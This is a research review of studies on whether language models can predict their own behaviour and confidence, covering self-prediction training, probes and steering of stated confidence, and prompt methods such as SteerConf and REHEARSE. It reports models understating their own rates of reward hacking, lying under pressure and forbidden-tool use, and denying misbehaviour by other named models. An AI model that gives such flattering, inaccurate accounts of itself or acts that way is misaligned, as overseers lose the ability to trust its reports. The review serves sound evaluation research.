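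On complete sets of questions, another model's activations were usually as useful as the model's own for predicting whether it would answer correctly. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a classifier could often predict one model's success by predicting the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew from the early layers onwards, which would be consistent with the activations containing a signal of whether the model has retrieved the fact.

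A model thus contains some information about its own chances of answering correctly, at least for factual recall. The experiment doesn't show that the model can report this information, because the classifiers read the activations directly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained each of two large models to predict both its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, then had them state their predictions. Given only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness. Some questions may be hard for both models and others easy for both, which could have hidden a small advantage in self-prediction here as well.

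### More favourable answers about "you"

Models consistently predicted better results when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the items. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves from a description and 2 points higher with the items. The wording made almost no difference on the measure of demographic bias, which can go in either direction.

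Blandfort and Pawar call this a favourable bias. They added the analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes a pattern rather than testing a prediction made in advance. The next table gives the signed bias for five evaluations, where a negative figure means the prediction was too low.

| Evaluation | Description: "you" | Description: AI agents | Exact items: "you" | Exact items: AI agents |
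|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 | +0.15 | +0.28 |
| Use of forbidden tools | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| Accuracy | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

A more favourable answer can also be more accurate. On reward hacking, models with only a description were almost exactly right on average about themselves and far too pessimistic about AI agents. Over all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents removed most of the tendency to understate harm, moving the average signed bias from −0.19 to −0.07 with a description and from −0.09 to −0.02 with the items. But individual predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error, ignoring direction, of 0.27 against 0.25 with a description and 0.24 against 0.23 with the items.

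Models often seem to answer "Would you change your answer?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which becomes 0%. They seem more likely to answer the question about AI agents by estimating how often something happens. In a check on six models that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents.

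Describing the behaviour in more detail could make models deny it more strongly. When the prompt explained that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Rewording the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time gave Llama 4 Maverick some ability to predict its use of forbidden tools (+0.47), but did not help other models. Predictions also did not improve with a survey technique in which the model reports only how many items on a list apply to it, so that it never has to admit to any particular one. This is evidence against the idea that models know their rates and are hiding them.

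Models sometimes also deny misbehavior by other models. When researchers asked six models about the use of forbidden tools by each of the six, identified by name, every model gave the same constant denial for all of them, including competitors' models. Asking about any particular model may be enough to produce a denial, whereas a question about "capable AI agents in general" does not implicate a specific model.

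### Names and the system prompt

The same six models also predicted each named model's accuracy by subject from a description. Their predictions correlated with the results at +0.16 when the named model was themselves and at +0.15 when it was another model. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than Llama 3.3 did.

When the models saw the exact questions, they seemed to predict their own accuracy better than another model's, with correlations of +0.41 and +0.21. But their predictions about another model correlated better with the answering model's accuracy (+0.28) than with the named model's (+0.21). Reading the question apparently gave the model some information about how well it would do, which it used whichever name the question contained. These figures come from the subjects used for development. On the 23 test subjects, the advantage of answers about "you" over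 answers applied to other models was only 0.03.

The appendices contain one comparison that changes a system message. Each model read a record of its own past behaviour, and in one version a system message named the model in the record, described it as another AI model and said that the figures were real measurements. Removing that message changed the average correlation by only 0.01. The message described whose record the model was reading, but did not tell the model what it was itself. Some of the evaluations also use system prompts, such as the airline's policy or the pressure to lie, to set up the situation in which the researchers measured behaviour.

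### Models trained to predict their own answers

Other researchers have found signs of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence can't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would say. A typical question gives the opening "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation, which the model can't write out first. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

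The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on types of prompt that were not in this training. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama predicted them (49.4% versus 36.6%), so the advantage of self-prediction can't be due to one model being more capable.

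Self-trained models were also better calibrated. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 for a model trained on the other's behaviour. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not its probability. This kind of calibration measures how well a model predicts its own answers, which doesn't require it to know whether they are true.

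Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it on any new questions about itself, yet its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%).

The paper suggests that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the method failed for long responses, for example when the model had to predict the sentiment of a film review it would write. The method also gave no advantage in predicting sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so with 76.5%. The two studies' results therefore agree on sycophancy, the behaviour that both tested.

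Binder and colleagues ask a model about one short response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar ask how a rate varies across many situations. To test whether the first ability leads to the second, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single responses rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its predicted and measured rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 with a description and from +0.45 to +0.50 with the exact items. They hypothesize that a model's next answer is present in the computation that produces it, whereas no single computation contains a rate over many situations, but they did not look inside the models to check.

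They also trained four models directly on rates, using each model's tendency to answer yes regardless of content. All four then predicted this tendency better on new categories of question, and Gemma 4 31B's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95. But the training also changed the tendency itself, and Qwen2.5 72B's predictions afterwards fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). The paper says that Llama 3.3's predictions also partly reflected its old behaviour, but the paper's table shows them fitting the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old (0.74). None of the training led to a general improvement in predictions on the other evaluations.

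Researchers also disagree about what an advantage like Binder's would prove. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data or built-in tendencies could let one model predict itself better than another model can, without any introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a model has to beat every method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that predicts its answer by simulating it may fail this standard, because an outsider could run the model and see the answer.

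Later results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two 8-billion-parameter models learned to predict how their behaviour would change if a prompt changed, but each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after the same training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from access to the model's written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning.

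### Describing a trained habit

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model can describe a habit it acquired in training even if no training example mentions the habit. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the earlier study's three set-ups with openly available models. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and another learned to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or revealing its aim.

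The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the trained habit in 100% of cases for risk, 85% for code and 56–66% for the word game. These models had received a very small update to a single layer. Adding one fixed vector to an unmodified model's activations produced nearly the same self-descriptions.

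Because a single vector is enough, the models may not be examining their own behaviour. A constant push towards risk could make a model choose risky lotteries and also make "risk" a more likely answer when it is asked about itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in the other's setting had little effect. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models may be adopting a separate persona for each setting rather than gaining a unified awareness of themselves.

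These questions are also much easier than those in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The habit is strong and nearly the same in every situation, so the model only has to name its direction. To predict its sycophancy in Blandfort and Pawar's study, a model has to work out in which of 23 subjects it gives in more often, and nobody trained it to give in uniformly. The experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues also included no question about AI systems in general. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models trained to see themselves as incapable changed their answers about other people nearly as much. A model trained to write insecure code might likewise say that AI systems usually write insecure code.

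Such self-descriptions can still change with behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings moved back after further training made them safer. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that a model's description of itself can also fail to match its behaviour, depending on the subject of the training.

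## How stated confidence arises inside the model and responds to instructions

Xu and colleagues found that a persona can change the confidence a model states while its accuracy stays about the same. This could happen if the stated figure depends only loosely on the information a model has about its chances of success. A simplified formula shows how a prompt might act. Let *a* be the information about likely success in the model's activations for a question, and *s* the confidence the model states:

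$$s=b+k\,a+e$$

Here *b* is the model's general level of confidence, *k* is how strongly the stated figure follows *a*, and *e* is everything else that affects that figure. A prompt that lowers *b* changes calibration but not discrimination, like the uniform shift in the earlier worked example. To improve discrimination, a prompt has to increase *k* relative to *e*, or improve *a*.

Several studies of models' internals are relevant to these quantities. None of them varied an identity description, so any conclusions from them about such descriptions are inferences.

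### An internal estimate of accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for *a* in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts this success rate from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it starts to answer.

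In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates on new questions, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. Another probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

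Signals along two such directions could still be correlated. To check this, Miao and Ungar tried to predict stated confidence from the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy. These directions explained less than 6% of the variation in stated confidence, which suggests that *k* was very small. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to be well calibrated but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

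That information may be more about the question than about the model. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations usually predicted whether a model's answers were correct about as well as the model's own activations did. Miao and Ungar didn't make this comparison. Their probe was also trained on graded answers, which a model doesn't have when a user asks how sure it is.

Miao and Ungar found that the relationship between the confidence and accuracy signals depended on what the prompt asked for. They computed a direction for confidence by subtracting average activations at low confidence from those at high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity of the two directions reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions partly opposed each other.

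Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes effort on a hard problem for engagement with it. However, they ask for the rating before the solution and report taking activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the expectation of solving the problem may be enough to produce the effect.

### Steering the stated figure

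Miao and Ungar next tested whether they could change stated confidence by changing the model's activations. They asked the model for confidence ratings under eleven versions of the prompt, ten of which included an added note. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Because each subtraction compared activations for the same question, the result largely reflects the notes' effect on the model.

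Two of the notes come close to a self-description. One begins "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities", and the other "You are a capable mathematical problem solver". Both also give instructions about the rating, and the first tells the model to stay below 20 on most problems, so any effect of the description alone is unknown. After a pilot, the researchers set an approximate target of 60–80% for the "capable" note and 95–100% for the prompt with no note. A flattering description therefore doesn't necessarily raise confidence, at least when it comes with a request for honesty and the model is already near the top of the scale.

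Adding or subtracting the resulting direction moved stated confidence across most of the scale. The table shows the averages on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

A direction computed from mathematics problems also worked on trivia questions in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen it moved average confidence only within a range of 53% to 64%. Directions taken from the base models also worked in the instruct models.

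The researchers then used steering to make the stated figure match the probe's estimate. For each question, the probe predicted the success rate, and the software applied the steering strength that produces that level of stated confidence on average. Expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but its figures give factors from 3.4 to 10.6.

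The probe's estimate influenced the model's stated confidence only because the researchers intervened. Showing users the probe's prediction directly would presumably have worked about as well. The experiment is good evidence that the activations contain useful information about accuracy and that the model's stated confidence can be changed independently of that information. It doesn't show whether the model could use the information without intervention, or whether a prompt could make it do so.

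### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced high stated confidence to particular parts of two small instruct models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, the researchers read the scores *ℓ* that the model gave to possible next numbers, and compared a set *H* of high numbers (70 to 99) with a set *L* of low ones (0 to 30):

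$$D=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}\ell(c)-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}\ell(c)$$

Zhao and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. In some cases the model became much less confident once the answer was right. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to its high confidence in the wrong answer.

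Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of *D*. The most important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were nearly all MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. In Llama they also included two attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Most of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components were the same for all three sets of questions.

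These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, regardless of its accuracy. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen wrongly answered "architect". Replacing such wrong answers lowered *D* by an average of 8.5 with the truth ("politician"), 8.2 with another wording of the truth ("political leader"), 7.7 with a plausible error ("priest") and 8.7 with something unrelated ("board game").

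This result arose partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In cases where the truth raised confidence, the ten components most responsible were entirely different. The models therefore have some parts that can raise confidence in a correct answer, as well as parts that raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten highest-ranked components while the model gave its rating. The answer was already fixed, so accuracy could not change. With the best setting for each model and set of questions, ECE fell by between 33% and 97%. This is direct evidence that stated confidence can change a great deal without changing the answers.

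The result is weaker evidence that the ratings became more informative. Qwen got 62.5% of MMLU questions right and gave an average rating of about 91%. The best intervention reduced its ECE from 0.28 to 0.19 and its Brier score from 0.31 to 0.26. Stating 62.5% every time would have scored better on both, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. The study doesn't report AUROC, so the intervention may mostly have lowered *b*.

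The wording of the confidence question also affected which components mattered. When the researchers rephrased it in three ways, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?", six to eight of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components stayed the same. The typical fall in *D* ranged from 3.4 to 10.6 with the new wordings, compared with 7.1 for the original. If a small rephrasing can have this effect, an identity description might too, but the researchers did not test one.

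### Limits of introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes from the case study on familiar people and things that a model may answer questions about its knowledge through a separate mechanism, without introspecting on its activations. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in Qwen, where the components that raised stated confidence overlapped little with those that retrieved the answer.

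As that paper defines it, a model introspects only if its report is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, and this influence must not run through text the model has already written. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training is accurate but hasn't introspected. The same is true of a model that repeats its name from the system prompt, or that states 60% confidence because the prompt says it usually succeeds 60% of the time.

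In the study's test for introspection, researchers added the activation pattern for a word, such as "dust", to a Claude model's activations. In the prompt, they told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it had noticed something, without having already mentioned the word, and then identified the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting and never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

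The result depended heavily on the prompt. When the model was asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without any explanation, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected word. Training also mattered, since none of the base models could distinguish trials with an injection from those without. A prompt can therefore affect whether a model uses an ability to report on its internal states, but the prompt that worked here explained the task and did not give the model a new identity.

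Another experiment examined how a model decides whether an answer is its own. The researchers made it look as if Claude had replied "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally called the word an accident. If the researchers had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it more often said that it had intended the word, and in one example it invented a false explanation. Injecting a different word did not have this effect. Claude's judgement therefore relied partly on its earlier activations.

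### From "very cautious" to "very confident"

In most applications, developers can change only the prompt. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked each question five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. The table shows how much each instruction changed GPT-3.5's average confidence across seven sets of questions, compared with the ordinary prompt.

| Prompt | Added instructions | Change in points |
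|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers; give low confidence almost always | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers; give high confidence almost always | −0.7 to +5.4 |

All four versions also told the model that it was making important decisions. Neither that statement nor the request to avoid misplaced confidence had much effect, and the "confident" prompt slightly lowered confidence. Confidence changed greatly only when the prompt specified what kind of figure to give. The "very confident" prompt could not raise confidence much because it was already close to 100%.

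On an object-counting task, the "very cautious" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence and also made it a better guide to which answers were right. With the ordinary prompt, the model was nearly always 100% confident but only about half of its answers were right, which gave an AUROC of 0.50. With the cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers still rated at 100% were right, compared with about 10% of those rated at 10%. Having to lower most of its ratings seems to have led the model to keep high ratings mainly for correct answers.

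This instruction increased *k* in the formula without telling the model anything about its ability. That result is the best reason to think that wording alone can bring out information a model already has. However, it comes from one task and an old model. The instruction may also have changed some answers, because the model gave its answer and its rating together.

SteerConf combines the five replies into one figure. If *μ* is the average of the five confidences, *σ* their standard deviation and *r* the share of replies that give the most common answer, the combined confidence is

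$$c=\mu\cdot r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose a model states 40%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, and four of its five answers agree. The average is 72%, the standard deviation is about 17 points, and the combined figure is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.81, or about 47%. The method treats confidence as more trustworthy when it stays stable under contrary instructions. Since *r* and the last factor are never above 1, the result can't exceed the average, which by itself tends to reduce overconfidence.

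Without step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf reduced average ECE from 0.42 to 0.21 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.23 to 0.16 in GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-4's average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.81, so the combined confidence scores also better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Much of SteerConf's gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the instructions. The consistency of GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompt, asked five times, gave an average AUROC of 0.73 across five sets of questions, compared with 0.75 for SteerConf. The varied instructions seem to have mattered more for LLaMA 3, whose average was 0.65 with the repeated prompt and 0.75 with SteerConf.

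The method also lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%, because it selects its final answer by matching the combined confidence to one of the five prompts. Taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, with slightly worse calibration. In a separate test by Miao and Ungar, SteerConf tripled Llama 3.1 8B's ECE. They appear to have used the base model, which may not follow such instructions reliably.

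### Feedback on past confidence

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models evidence about how well calibrated they had been. A model first plays a game of 50 questions from TruthfulQA, each with four options, and states a confidence *c* between 25% and 99%. Its score for each answer is

$$S_{\text{right}}=30\log_2(4c),\qquad S_{\text{wrong}}=30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right)$$

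Under this scoring rule, an answer given at 90% confidence earns 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60 points, while a wrong one loses 187. The rule is proper, like the Brier score, so the model earns the most on average by stating its actual confidence.

The record of the game then goes at the start of the prompt for every new question. It shows each answer with its confidence and score, the model's running accuracy and average confidence, and a verdict such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested the record and the reasoning instruction separately on four models and three new sets of questions.

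| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning accounts for most of the improvement, largely by making the models more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, for example, rose from 13% to 85%. When the models already reasoned step by step, adding the record reduced ECE further but lowered AUROC slightly. The record seems to have corrected the models' overall confidence without helping them identify the questions they would get wrong. Barkan and colleagues' contracts, which also gave feedback, had a similar result.

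The scores themselves may not matter much. For comparison, Fang and colleagues used a rule that adds *c* − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call this rule proper too, but it isn't. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is

$$(2q-1)(c-0.25)$$

This rises with *c* whenever *q* is above one half, so a model that is right 60% of the time would do best by always stating 99%. Yet average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the two rules. The models may have responded mainly to the running accuracy and the verdict, which appear in the record under both rules.

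Ten rounds often worked as well as 50, which also suggests that the models needed only a rough summary. Fang and colleagues did not test giving a model another model's record or a false record, so it is unclear whether the models learned something about themselves or just became more cautious after reading about mistakes.

### What an identity description supplies

REHEARSE gives the model facts about its past performance. SteerConf's strongest prompts instead tell it what kind of confidence figure to state. Giving the model a name, or describing it as an agent with a lasting identity, does neither and can affect confidence only indirectly, for example if the model has learned that characters of that kind sound sure of themselves.

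Indirect cues can affect stated confidence, although GPT-3.5 responded weakly to the milder SteerConf prompts. The demographic roles in Xu and colleagues' experiments changed some models' estimates without mentioning what figure to give. An identity description could therefore shift *b* through a stereotype. It could conceivably also increase *k*, as the "very cautious" prompt seems to have done, if it led the model to use more of the scale. A description that added a record of successes and failures would supply the same kind of information as REHEARSE, whatever name it gave the model.

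Miao and Ungar's method could help tell these effects apart. Researchers could give a model several identity descriptions and measure its stated confidence, its success rate and the probe's estimate under each one. If only the stated confidence changed, and by a similar amount on every question, the description would have affected *b*. If stated confidence began to follow the probe's estimate more closely, the description would have increased *k*. The researchers would need to check the probe against actual results under every description, because a new persona could change the activations and make the probe inaccurate.
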